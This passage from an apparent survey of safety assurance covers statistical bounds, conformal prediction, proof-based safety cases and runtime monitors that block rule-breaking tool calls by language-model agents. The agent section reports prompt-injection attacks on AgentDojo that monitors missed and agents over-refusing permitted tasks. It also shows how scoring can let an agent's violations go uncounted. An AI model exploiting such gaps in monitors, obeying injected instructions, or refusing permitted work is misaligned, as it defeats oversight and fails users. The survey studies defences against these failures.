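The same test supports many pairs of success rate and confidence level. After 3,000 runs without failure, a team can claim a success rate of at least 99.85% at 99% confidence, or at least 99.98% at 50% confidence. A safety case that gives only one of the two numbers leaves the claim undefined. Multiplying them does not give a meaningful overall probability of safety.

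The calculation also requires the developer to fix the system and the number of runs in advance. A system that fails in 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer tests 20 retrained versions with the same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The safety case therefore has to include the versions that failed.

### Conformal prediction

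The bound from 3,000 runs is the same for every run. Conformal prediction instead gives a bound for the run in progress, which suits a monitor. Suppose a network predicts the robustness score of a car's next ten seconds under the rule that the car stays more than 5 metres from a cyclist. The engineers calibrate the prediction as follows.

1. They take 99 runs that the network did not see in training, and subtract the true score from the predicted score in each. A large difference means that the network was too optimistic.
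2. They sort the 99 differences and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.4 metres.
3. In a new run, they subtract 0.4 metres from the predicted score. A prediction of 1 metre becomes a lower bound of 0.6 metres.

The lower bound is correct with a probability of at least 95%. If the new run is of the same kind as the other 99, its difference is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds however large or inaccurate the network is, although a less accurate network makes the correction larger.

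The technical condition is exchangeability, which means every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the method as free of assumptions about the data's distribution. This is true in that nobody has to know the distribution, but the new run must still come from the same one. The example counts a whole run as one item of data because successive images from one drive resemble each other and so are usually not exchangeable.

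The 95% is an average over both situations and possible sets of calibration runs. If one run in ten takes place at night, the bound could be correct in 98% of daytime runs but only 68% of night runs. With only 99 calibration runs, the true figure for a particular monitor could easily be 92% or 98%. A single conformal percentage therefore combines the probability and the confidence, which Peper and colleagues treat separately.

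In the control study, the monitor puts conformal bounds around a predicted trajectory and calculates the lowest robustness score of any trajectory within them. If that score is negative, a safety override takes over from the learned controller.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the bounds before deployment. It calibrates a bound on the perception network's error in each region of the state space, then uses these bounds in a reachability analysis to obtain sets that contain the system's future states with 95% confidence. The two test cases are a simulated car that uses camera images to climb out of a valley and a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser measurements. In the first, the error depends mainly on the car's position. The study compares its method with an earlier one that sets a single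 bound for each time step, so each bound has to cover the error at every position the car could have reached by then.

### Distribution shift

All these methods infer future behaviour from past data. The main objection to them is distribution shift, in which the system meets inputs with different frequencies from those in the data. Going by the TaxiNet results, a team that tested only in bright light would calculate a 3% risk, but an aircraft that then taxied in the dark would face a 55% risk. Thirty thousand more runs in bright light would make the 3% estimate more precise without measuring the risk in the dark.

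Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the 11,108 images represent it. They leave relaxing both assumptions to future work. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that researchers typically learn temporal formulas from runs under controlled conditions, and that runs in service may differ.

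The TaxiNet design does handle one kind of shift. If the aircraft drifts towards the edge more often than it did when the photographs were taken, the Markov chain calculates the new frequencies, because it uses only the error rates for each position. Those rates are less certain near the edges, however, because there were 4,084 images from the central band and only 398 from the band at the far left.

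### Intervals instead of single rates

One response is to replace each measured error rate with a range and have the model checker find the worst combination. Cleaveland and colleagues did this for a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. They widened each interval because the rate can change within a bin as the car gets closer.

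All the intervals have to be correct together, so each needs a higher confidence level than the final result. With 20 bins, 95% confidence overall requires 99.75% for each interval. For a bin with 100 images and no misses, this raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3.0% to 5.8%. Narrower bins contain fewer images, which makes the intervals wider still, while the intervals for broader bins must be widened more to allow for changes within each bin.

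The team tested the method on an artificial detector with known detection rates, in a car that starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. At every bin width, the resulting range contained the car's actual probability of stopping safely. Without the extra widening, the range contained it only when the bins were very narrow. A fitted curve sets the amount of widening, and the proof assumes that the true detection rates vary no more than the curve does.

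These intervals protect against an unlucky sample, but not against conditions missing from the data, such as fog. Peper and colleagues therefore build a model with intervals from the original environment, collect runs in a new environment, and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. If that probability is high, the old guarantee carries over with that degree of confidence.

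This check requires someone to record the system's true states in the new environment, so the shift must already have happened or be easy to stage. The result is a degree of belief that starts from a uniform prior, which makes it different in meaning from a Clopper-Pearson confidence level. Each state has its own value. The theorem covers the most conservative way of combining these values, but states with little data make the combined value too low to be useful, so in practice the team reports the median. Up to half of the states may fit the old model less well than the median suggests.

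### Conformal bounds with a margin for change

Conformal methods can allow for a limited distribution shift. Engineers choose a measure of the difference between distributions, assume that the distribution of future data stays within a certain distance of the calibration distribution, and enlarge the correction accordingly. The control study describes this for a family of measures called f-divergences.

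Total variation distance, which belongs to this family, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is at most 0.03, a bound that is correct 98% of the time on the old distribution is correct at least 95% of the time on the new one. To get such a bound, the engineers would take the 98th smallest of their 99 differences instead of the 95th, which generally makes the bound looser. If the distance could be 0.05, they would need a bound that is always correct on the old distribution, and no finite number of calibration runs can guarantee one.

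The engineers cannot tell from the calibration data how large the distance will be, so they have to justify the value they assume in some other way. A change from day to night could easily produce a distance above 0.05.

The covariate-shift study relies on more specific knowledge. Under covariate shift, some situations become more common and others rarer, but what follows from each situation stays the same. The study adapts both the learned formula and its decision threshold to the situations expected in service. This helps if night drives only become more frequent, but not if new headlights change what the camera records at night.

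### Reliability weighted by use

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that keeps the frequency of inputs in use separate from the test data. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates the misclassification rate in each with the help of robustness tests, and weights each rate by how often the region occurs in use. The sum of the weighted rates is the probability of misclassifying a random input. If the pattern of use changes, the engineers change the weights and keep the tests.

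With the TaxiNet results, if 10% of journeys take place entirely in the dark and the rest in bright light, the risk is at most 0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 55.1% = 8.2%. An airport with mostly night flights could calculate its own figure without taking new photographs.

The result's accuracy depends on the weights, and it is still an average. A fleet with an acceptable average of 8.2% would contain some aircraft that taxi only at night and face 55%. Dong and colleagues also measure errors per input, so someone has to convert their figure into a rate per run and account for dependence between steps. Their safety-case templates require the developer to defend each stage of the estimate, including the weights.

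An average matters less if the system can measure the conditions it is in. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes doing this for automated valet parking. The car measures conditions such as light, rain and fog, and a probabilistic model called a Bayesian network uses them to estimate, with a variance, how likely the object detector is to work correctly at that moment. The engineers need evidence of how the detector performs at each level of rain, including heavy rain, which the paper defines as more than 0.77 centimetres an hour.

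## Combining proofs and tests in one safety argument

The safety case for a car with a learned camera system has to combine several kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove properties of the conventional software, but they have to test the learned parts, and for sensors from another company they may have only the supplier's guarantee. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines all three in one checked assurance case (like a safety case, but it can also cover properties such as security). The tool also calculates a lower bound on how often the whole system meets its specification.

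### Three kinds of evidence

A ScenicProver user divides the system into components and gives each one a contract (A, G), written in an extension of LTLf. For each contract, the tool needs a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies it, and a confidence level for that bound. The user can support a contract in three ways:

- Tests: the tool simulates random runs, counts how many satisfy the contract and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound. This works for any component that the tool can run, including a neural network.
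- Proofs: the user supplies a proof for the theorem prover Lean 4. If Lean accepts it, the bound is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The tool can translate only simple programs without loops into Lean.
- Assumptions: the user enters a bound and a confidence level, for example from a supplier's data sheet, and the tool accepts them without checking.

The main example is an automatic emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres from the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and a small program passes on the median of the three estimates. Another program, the safety filter, commands full braking whenever the estimated distance is too short.

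| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The median program outputs the middle value | Proof |
| The safety filter commands full braking below a set distance | Proof |
| Radar and laser are each accurate to 0.1 m in their rated conditions | Assumed, with certainty |
| Full braking cuts the speed by 0.9 m/s per step, or stops the car | Assumed, in 99% of runs at 99.9% confidence |
| The median is accurate to 0.1 m in all other conditions | Tests |

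Another Lean proof shows that the car keeps its distance if the distance estimate, the safety filter and the brakes all meet their contracts. This proof assumes that the speedometer is accurate and that neither car goes faster than 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h.

### Adding up the possible failures

Suppose the distance estimate meets its contract in at least 95.59% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%. The estimate then fails in at most 4.41% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%. In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never happen in the same run, so 5.41% of runs contain one or the other. At least 94.59% of runs contain neither. If the two bounds are p₁ and p₂, the bound for the combined system is

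p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is the union bound. It holds even if the failures are related, for example because rain affects both the sensors and the brakes. If the failures were independent, multiplying the two bounds would give 94.63%, which is hardly better.

The confidence levels multiply. If each of two bounds is correct with 99.9% confidence, both are correct with 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8% confidence. This step requires the evidence for the bounds to be independent, so that an unlucky sample in one test does not make an unlucky sample in another more likely. The failures themselves need not be independent. Vin and colleagues assume independent evidence throughout.

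At such high confidence levels, the assumption makes little difference, because the worst-case calculation 99.9% + 99.9% − 100% also gives 99.8%. An error that affects all the evidence is more serious. If engineers run two tests in the same faulty simulator, both bounds may be wrong, and neither confidence level accounts for that.

The union bound becomes weak when many contracts are uncertain. If twenty contracts each hold in 99% of runs, the bound guarantees only that all twenty hold together in at least 80% of runs. A proved contract does not lower the bound, so it is better to prove every contract that can be proved and test only the rest.

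### Counting proved cases as passed tests

The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them. If the car ahead is 20 metres away and the radar reads 20.05 and the laser 19.95, then the median is between 19.95 and 20.05 whatever the camera reads. If the radar and laser are both accurate to within 0.1 metres, the median is too, even if the learned camera is completely wrong.

The suppliers guarantee this accuracy for the laser only when the air is free of rain and snow, and for the radar only when the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. Both conditions hold in 35% of the simulated cases. The engineers can therefore use Lean to prove the distance contract for those cases from the suppliers' guarantees, and have to test only the other 65%.

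They now have two contracts for the same component, one for the rated conditions and one for everything else. The standard ways of combining them require both contracts to hold, so ScenicProver would apply the union bound and subtract the possible failures of each. Vin and colleagues introduce a new operation, the weak merge, which turns (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) into a contract with the assumption "A₁ or A₂" and the required behaviour "G₁ or G₂". Since A₁ is either true or false of each run, the bound is a weighted average:

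P(A₁) × p₁ + (1 − P(A₁)) × p₂

Here P(A₁) is the share of runs in which A₁ is true, p₁ is the bound for those runs, and p₂ is the bound for the others.

The engineers don't know P(A₁) exactly, so the tool counts cases instead. For each case, it draws a random starting scene and looks up the weather and the width of the car ahead. If both are within the sensors' ratings, the tool records a pass without simulating the run. Otherwise, it simulates the run. It then calculates one Clopper-Pearson bound from all the cases. This saves time only if the starting scene determines whether the conditions hold. If rain could begin halfway through a run, the tool would have to simulate the run to check them.

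The merged contract can be weaker than either of the originals. If one contract required an accuracy of 0.1 metres and the other 5 metres, the merged contract would guarantee only 5 metres. In the braking example, both contracts require 0.1 metres, so merging them does not weaken the guarantee.

### The braking study

After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver established that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. Without the weak merge, the lower bound after eight hours was 91.55% at the same confidence. Fifteen minutes of testing with the merge gave a better bound than eight hours without it.

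In the assurance case that Vin and colleagues print for the 91.55% result, the tool tested the distance estimate in all conditions but still used the proof about the safety filter and the assumed 99% for the brakes. The entire improvement therefore comes from the distance estimate, whose bound rose from 92.55% to 95.59%. This differs slightly from their description of the 91.55% as the result of testing the system as a whole.

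The published counts also raise doubt about the assumed sensor guarantees. When the tool simulated all conditions, the distance estimate violated its contract in 220 of 3,594 valid runs, or 6.1%. When it simulated only conditions outside the sensors' ratings, the estimate failed in 197 of 3,643 runs, or 5.4%. If the estimate never failed inside the ratings, as the proof implies, the overall rate should be about 3.6%. The gap between 3.6% and the observed 6.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

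One possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes exceeded its 0.1-metre limit even in its rated conditions, though the two analyses may have differed in some other way. If the sensors did exceed their limits, 94.59% is too high even for the simulator. The tool would not have detected this, because it never simulates the cases that the proof covers. Engineers could check by simulating a few hundred of those cases.

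### The drone study

In the other study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The drone must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer whenever it is too far from either. It estimates its position by satellite and visual-inertial odometry, which works out movement from camera images and motion sensors. The suppliers' guarantees for these sensors are again assumptions, as is a limit on how far the drone's movement can differ from its commands. The rated conditions for reception and wind all hold in 53% of the simulated scenes.

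After eight hours, the bound was 99.81% with the weak merge and 99.61% for testing the whole drone, both at 99.9% confidence. Neither analysis found a failure, so the gain comes entirely from the number of cases. Testing the whole drone produced 1,752 successful runs. With the weak merge, the tool simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as passes, for a total of 3,718 cases. Doubling the number of cases without a failure roughly halves the highest failure rate consistent with the data, which here fell from 0.39% to 0.19%.

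People wrote the braking system's proofs by hand, which took a long time. The AI assistant Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, although the two systems are similarly complex. ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts, and Lean rejects any incorrect proof, so a mistake by the AI does not produce a false theorem. Lean cannot check whether the contracts themselves are right.

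If the carmaker retrains its camera network, it has to repeat only the tests for the 65% of cases outside the sensors' ratings, because none of the proofs depends on the camera.

### What the two bounds apply to

Both bounds apply to simulated systems. Vin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The 94.59% would hold on real roads only if weather, traffic and sensor errors were about as frequent in the simulator as they are on those roads.

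Neither study used a neural network. Vin and colleagues describe the car's camera as a system based on machine learning, but they simulate its output as the true distance plus a small random error. The radar and laser readings are also true distances with errors added, and the drone's sensor readings are true positions with errors added. Real networks make errors that are harder to model. TaxiNet's errors, for example, depended heavily on the light, and a real camera system can miss a car altogether. The studies demonstrate the method of calculation but provide no evidence about how well it works with a learned camera system.

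### Linking claims to machine-checked evidence

ScenicProver prints its result as a tree of contracts, with the evidence for each. A complete safety case also contains claims that nobody can write as a contract, such as "the engineers have identified all the hazards". *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues, 2019) combines both kinds of claim in Isabelle/SACM, a tool built on the theorem prover Isabelle. SACM is a standard format for storing assurance cases as data.

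The author writes each claim in a safety case as text, which can include links to theorems, definitions and other claims. Isabelle checks every link as the author types and shows an error message if, for example, a claim is said to support another claim that doesn't exist. If someone changes a definition, Isabelle reruns every proof that depends on it and immediately flags any that no longer work.

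Nemouchi and colleagues tried this on Tokeneer, a conventional system that controls the door to a secure area with cards and fingerprints. One of its requirements is that the door unlocks only for someone with valid credentials. Earlier engineers had argued partly in words that the system met this requirement. The team modelled the system in Isabelle, formally verified the part of the requirement that covers ordinary users, and linked the result to the corresponding claim.

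The argument itself was kept outside Isabelle's logic so that it could include informal reasoning. Isabelle therefore checks that a cited theorem exists and has a proof, but not that the theorem supports the claim. An author who attached a theorem about the alarm to a claim about the lock would get no error.

Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, address a different weakness. Safety cases usually cite verification results that someone produced separately. When engineers change the software, nothing reruns the verification, and the case may continue to cite results for an old version. Their method makes verification part of building the case:

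1. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, using a template.
2. A program translates the requirement into a formal statement.
3. A suitable tool checks the statement against a model of the robot's software. The tools include PRISM for probabilities, Isabelle for proofs and FDR, a model checker for communicating processes.
4. Another program turns the result into evidence and inserts it into the safety case.

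After a change to the model, steps 2 to 4 can run again without human help, but if a requirement changes, someone still has to rewrite it. One case study is a robot that removes screws and adapts its behaviour when it meets a new type of screw. Yan and colleagues suggest that such a robot could update its own safety case before adopting a change, and reject any change that would compromise safety.

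The evidence is about the model of the software, so someone still has to show that the robot's code follows the model. A learned component would need separate evidence that it behaves as the model assumes.

### Errors that a checker can and cannot find

Once a safety case is in a form that a computer can read, a program can look for several kinds of error.

- Missing premises: Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, restrict arguments to a few standard building blocks, which makes this check simple. The argument must be connected and have a single top claim, and in the basic case every branch must end in evidence or in a marked assumption.
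- Invalid steps: if the claims are formulas, a proof checker can reject a conclusion that does not follow. Lean would not accept that a sensor accurate to 0.1 metres is therefore accurate to 0.05 metres.
- Stale evidence: if the case records what each result depends on, a program can flag or repeat any result that a change has affected.

A checker cannot find a false premise or an ambiguous word. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* illustrates this with a fictional Desert Bank. Banks are next to rivers and Desert Bank is a bank, so a logic program derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. Every step is valid, but the two premises use "bank" in different senses.

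Graydon also cites an earlier review of three real safety arguments, which found 45 errors of reasoning. The most common were using the wrong reasons for a claim (16) and misusing language (10). None of the seven kinds of error was strictly a matter of logical form. A proof checker would accept the rule "if the code has been reviewed and the unit tests have passed, the program meets its deadlines", because it cannot check what code review can establish. A person has to notice that neither premise is about deadlines.

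### The case for deductive arguments

In a deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive step they only make it likely. Graydon gives a typical example of an inductive step, which concludes that the engineers have dealt with every hazard because they searched for hazards adequately and dealt with every one they found. An accident caused by a hazard the search missed would refute the conclusion, even though both premises were true.

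Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose that steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In the example, they would add the premise that the engineers have found all the hazards. In their 2024 paper, they argue that an inductive step either is a fallacy or lacks a premise, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw. Writing the premise down gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

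The claims can stay in ordinary language. Philosophers coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticise this style, but Bloomfield and Rushby adopt it "with pride". They keep complicated mathematics out of the argument. A case would contain the claim that a program satisfies its specification, with a verifier's output as evidence and further claims about why the verifier can be trusted. A proof about a neural network could enter a safety case in the same way.

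### Graydon's doubts and the replies

Graydon surveyed twenty papers, published between 1992 and 2014, that propose writing all or part of an assurance argument formally. None offers substantial evidence that this helps, or even that the errors it would prevent are common. Formalisation could also make a system less safe if people misunderstand the argument. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use safety cases, and many of them cannot read formal logic.

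The objection about readers applies to arguments written in symbols, but it is much weaker against Bloomfield and Rushby's current approach, in which a manager can read every claim.

Another of Graydon's objections does apply to them. Adding the premise "all hazards have been identified" makes the step deductive, but Graydon says this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Nobody can prove that premise, so engineers must still infer it from the quality of their search for hazards.

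Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the uncertainty remains, but they think it is useful to move it into a separate premise, where reviewers can examine it instead of overlooking it inside a larger step. They expect developers to have considered every credible objection and to be confident that none would change the decision, but they do not require certainty.

Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers find more flaws this way. Graydon proposes several, such as measuring how much time reviewers would save if they no longer had to check for errors of logical form, and how well people from different professions understand a formal argument. Rushby had also called for such experiments, and Graydon credits him as the only author in the survey to present the benefit as an untested hypothesis.

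### Confidence in a long deductive argument

A deductive argument needs all its premises to be true, so small doubts add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to part of a safety case for the claim that an advanced AI system could not significantly help cyber attackers. This part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve for judgements about future events, and harder still in a complete safety case.

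The arithmetic is the same as in ScenicProver's union bound, but here the percentages express how strongly someone believes a claim, while in ScenicProver they are shares of runs. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the rule for general use with beliefs (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Suppose testing and code analysis each give 95% confidence that a program has no serious fault. Agreement between two different methods should increase confidence, but the rule reduces it to 90%.

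In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several supports. If the supports address the same concern in different ways, confidence in the claim can rise. They argue that the method also avoids a problem Graydon and Holloway found in twelve earlier proposals for calculating confidence, all of which could produce implausible results. The union bound is still appropriate for the braking system, because the car needs both an accurate distance and working brakes.

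### Inductive evidence about learned systems

Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI must combine deduction with empirical and statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation. Developers cannot derive a large model's behaviour from a design. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against either, so evaluators compare the model with the people or software it would replace and conclude that it is no worse. That conclusion is inductive, and those people or that software may never have been certified.

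A defender of deductive arguments can reply that a premise may be statistical. ScenicProver's argument, for example, has two premises, that the system passed a certain number of random tests and that those tests represent real use. The conclusion is that the failure rate in real use is below a certain bound at a certain confidence. The second premise is now the inductive part of the argument.

This helps when engineers can investigate that premise. For the braking system, they could compare simulated radar errors with measured ones. For a general-purpose model, the premise might have to be that the tests reveal every dangerous capability. Stating that premise helps a regulator see the argument's weakness, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

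Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can establish very high confidence in a learned component directly. Their 2024 paper on confidence explains why testing alone is not enough even for conventional software. If a system runs for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without one. Airliners are allowed about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so a test would have to last roughly 115,000 years.

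Proofs and a thorough understanding of the design let engineers infer more from the same tests. If engineers are already 95% confident that a program has no critical faults, n hours without a failure make it likely that about 10n more will follow. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this depth of understanding is currently infeasible for learned components. They therefore recommend placing simpler, conventionally engineered programs around these components to detect and correct unsafe behaviour, so that the safety case relies mainly on those programs.

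In dry weather behind a wide car, the braking system follows this advice, since radar and laser together outvote the camera. In heavy rain, the laser may fail, and the median can then depend on the camera. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a program that guards a self-driving car often needs machine learning itself to recognise other vehicles. They suggest using several different sensors and dividing the operating conditions into small regions, but accept that some of the evidence must still come from the learned components.

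## Rules for the actions of language-model agents

Bloomfield and Rushby advise guarding a learned component with a simpler program, which is easier to do for many agents than for a car. Agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that send an email or change a customer's order. The guard only has to read the tool's name and the values the model passes to it, both of which are in a fixed format.

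### Text and tool calls

When a language-model agent apologises to a customer and issues a refund, the refund is a call such as `refund(order=7, amount=40)`. The calls in one session form a trace, so engineers can state rules about them in temporal logic, as they do for lifts and robots. The model can word the apology in countless ways, and nobody can write a formula that separates the acceptable wordings from the others.

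The model remains stochastic, so the same request may lead to a refund in one session and a question in the next. The checker is a conventional program that always gives the same verdict for the same calls and results, whichever model produced them. Engineers can therefore guarantee that no refund above a limit goes through, whatever the model proposes, just as a small program could limit each change in the vasopressor dose. The guarantee does not cover the model's text, which can give the customer false information even when the model follows every rule about refunds.

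### A refund rule in ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a checker of this kind called ContrAgent. Its rules use a fixed list of predicates, which it evaluates without a language model. Some are yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent is calling a certain tool or the caller has a certain permission. Others compare a number, such as an amount or a running count of calls, with a limit.

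Consider a shop that requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. In LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for traces that end, the rule is:

((¬refund U approve) ∨ □¬refund) ∧ □(refund ⇒ amount ≤ 42)

The first half means that the agent either makes no refund until an approval occurs or makes no refund at all. The published example omits the second option, so it requires an approval in every session. A session in which a customer only asked about opening hours would therefore end in a violation.

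ContrAgent compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to the latest call. Three states are enough for this formula: "not approved", "approved" and "violated". The automaton can never leave "violated", so ContrAgent blocks any call that would lead there.

| Proposed call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
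| Look up the order | not approved | allowed | not approved |
| Refund $40 | not approved | blocked | not approved |
| Approve | not approved | allowed | approved |
| Refund $50 | approved | blocked | approved |
| Refund $40 | approved | allowed | approved |

A blocked call never runs, and ContrAgent removes it from the trace, so the state stays the same. The agent receives a message identifying the rule and, where possible, the missing step. In practice, after each call ContrAgent keeps only the part of the formula that still has to hold, rather than building the whole automaton. The check therefore takes no longer at the end of a long session than at the start.

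The formula would also allow a second refund of $40, because one approval covers the rest of the session. If the shop wants one refund per approval, someone has to specify that too, for example by limiting the number of refunds.

### Broken assumptions and broken requirements

A ContrAgent rule is a contract (A, G). The assumption A may refer only to things that the agent does not control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. For the refund, A might be that the shop's policy service always returns valid data. At any point in a session, the contract has one of three values:

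- Fail: the agent has broken G in a way that nothing later can repair, and A may still hold.
- Idle: the environment has broken A in a way that nothing later can repair, so the contract requires nothing of the agent.
- Active: neither has happened.

During a live session, ContrAgent blocks a call that breaks G. It can also withhold a tool result that breaks A, although withholding it does not undo anything the tool has already done. Knowing whether G or A was broken helps engineers decide whether to repair the agent or the service.

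This distinction can also result in an agent's violations being disregarded when ContrAgent scores a recording, because the final value is "idle" whenever the complete trace violates A. If the agent makes an unapproved refund at step 3 and the policy service returns invalid data at step 9, the refund does not count against the agent. The braking supervisor had the same problem, since a single reading of 31 metres at the end of a drive meant that no earlier violation counted. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if A depends on later events, blame is provisional until the trace is complete. Safety cases that cite these scores should therefore report the idle sessions separately.

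### Why blocking cannot enforce a follow-up

The shop may also want the agent to send a confirmation after every refund, written □(refund ⇒ ◇confirm). This is a liveness property. After a refund, the agent can look up another order, answer a question or do nothing, and a later confirmation would still satisfy the rule. No single call breaks the rule, so ContrAgent has no call to block. The violation becomes definite only when the session ends, after the customer has received the money.

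ContrAgent handles such rules with reminders. At the end of the session, it lists any open duties and prompts the agent to perform them, and it records a failure if the agent does not. Engineers can also write a stricter rule, □(refund ⇒ X confirm), which requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action after a refund. ContrAgent can then reject every other action, but it still cannot make the agent send the confirmation. If a missing confirmation would be serious, it is safer to have the refund tool send it.

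### Results on four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Test | Result with ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Live customer service under written procedures | 90% of permitted tasks completed, 98% of forbidden tasks stopped |
| AgentDojo | Recordings in which tool results contain hostile instructions | Successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3% |
| R-Judge | 571 recordings, 301 of them unsafe | 87.0% of unsafe recordings found, 97.0% of alarms correct |
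| τ²-bench | Recordings of customer service under written policies | No task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts was free of violations |

SOPBench is the only live test. Without rules, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but stopped on only 32% of forbidden ones. With the rules in its prompt, it stopped on 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones, because it refused too often. When another language model judged each call, the figures were 98% and 24%. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task, less than either alternative.

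On AgentDojo, ContrAgent checked each recording only up to the first call it would have blocked, so the result does not show what the agents would have done after a block. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call, so such rules do not cover them. A version with rules learned from the attacks reduced their success rate to 1.7%, but the team tested it on those same attacks.

The τ²-bench result depends heavily on one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97–99% of the runs that otherwise succeeded. Without the rule, it completed 19–59% of tasks, depending on the domain, in all four attempts with no violations. Counting violations gives a breach of this rule the same weight as a missing approval, so a safety case needs separate results for each rule.

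### Soteria: checking a plan before the first call

The refund formula does not connect an approval to a particular order. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write their rules in first-order logic, which can make that connection. One of their rules for an airline is, with shorter names:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: CheckNotFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Here c and c′ are calls, and ≺ means "comes before". Before the agent cancels a reservation, it must have checked that reservation and found that the passenger has not flown any part of it. Other rules track data between calls, for example by requiring that a refund amount come from the reservation and not be made up by the model.

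Soteria has the language model write a plan before calling any tool. The plan is a graph of steps, with conditions that decide which branch to take. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the rules. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, cancels it if the booking is at most 24 hours old, and refuses otherwise. The two branches cover every case, so the plan cannot get stuck. Dafny still rejects it, because the path to the cancellation never checks whether the passenger has flown. The model then receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

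The proof covers only the plan, and the agent may deviate from it. A run-time monitor therefore checks each call against the rules used in the proof and blocks violations. The plan also shows the agent which steps remain open.

Soteria had no violations in tests on 207 tasks with four language models. The other methods kept at most 93% of tasks free of violations for any model and benchmark. In a separate experiment on airline tasks, plans that had gone through verification but ran without the monitor left 80% of tasks free of violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 58% with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100%, so the firm guarantee comes from the monitor.

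The 100% is also close to true by definition, because it means that the agents broke none of the team's 98 formulas, and the monitor enforces those same formulas. The team checked the formulas by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark, and corrected or added some while auditing the results. Breaking a rule that was missing from the list would not have counted as a violation.

### VIGIL: checking a trace with a constraint solver

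*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written rules of "skills", packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. Its rule language has six temporal forms. A rule can forbid a step altogether, allow it only after another step, or require another step to follow it, either at any later time or within a set number of events. It can also require a matter to be settled by the end of the run, or forbid a step until another has happened.

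Variables let a rule connect an agent's steps. For example, a rule can require the agent to validate an intermediate result x before it uses x. In one recorded run under this rule, an agent processed dashcam video by estimating the camera's own motion and using the estimate to pick out moving objects. It validated only the final output, which passed every format check. Each call looked correct by itself, but the agent broke the rule because it never validated the motion estimate.

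VIGIL turns the trace into a list of facts and treats the list as complete, so a validation that is not listed counts as not having happened. It then uses a constraint solver to check, separately for each rule, whether the facts and the rule can both be true. A result of "unsat" means the run broke the rule, whereas from a neural-network verifier it means the property is proved. The solver also identifies a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which can be used to find the call at fault.

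In 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation, VIGIL found 69 violations and raised 8 false alarms, for a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. A language model that read the whole trace found 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The solver took 0.27 seconds of that, and a language model that translated the rules into formulas took almost all the rest.

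VIGIL's list contains only the actions the agent took through tool calls. If the agent starts a script, the list may omit the script's steps, so treating the list as complete would be a mistake.

### Language models as translators

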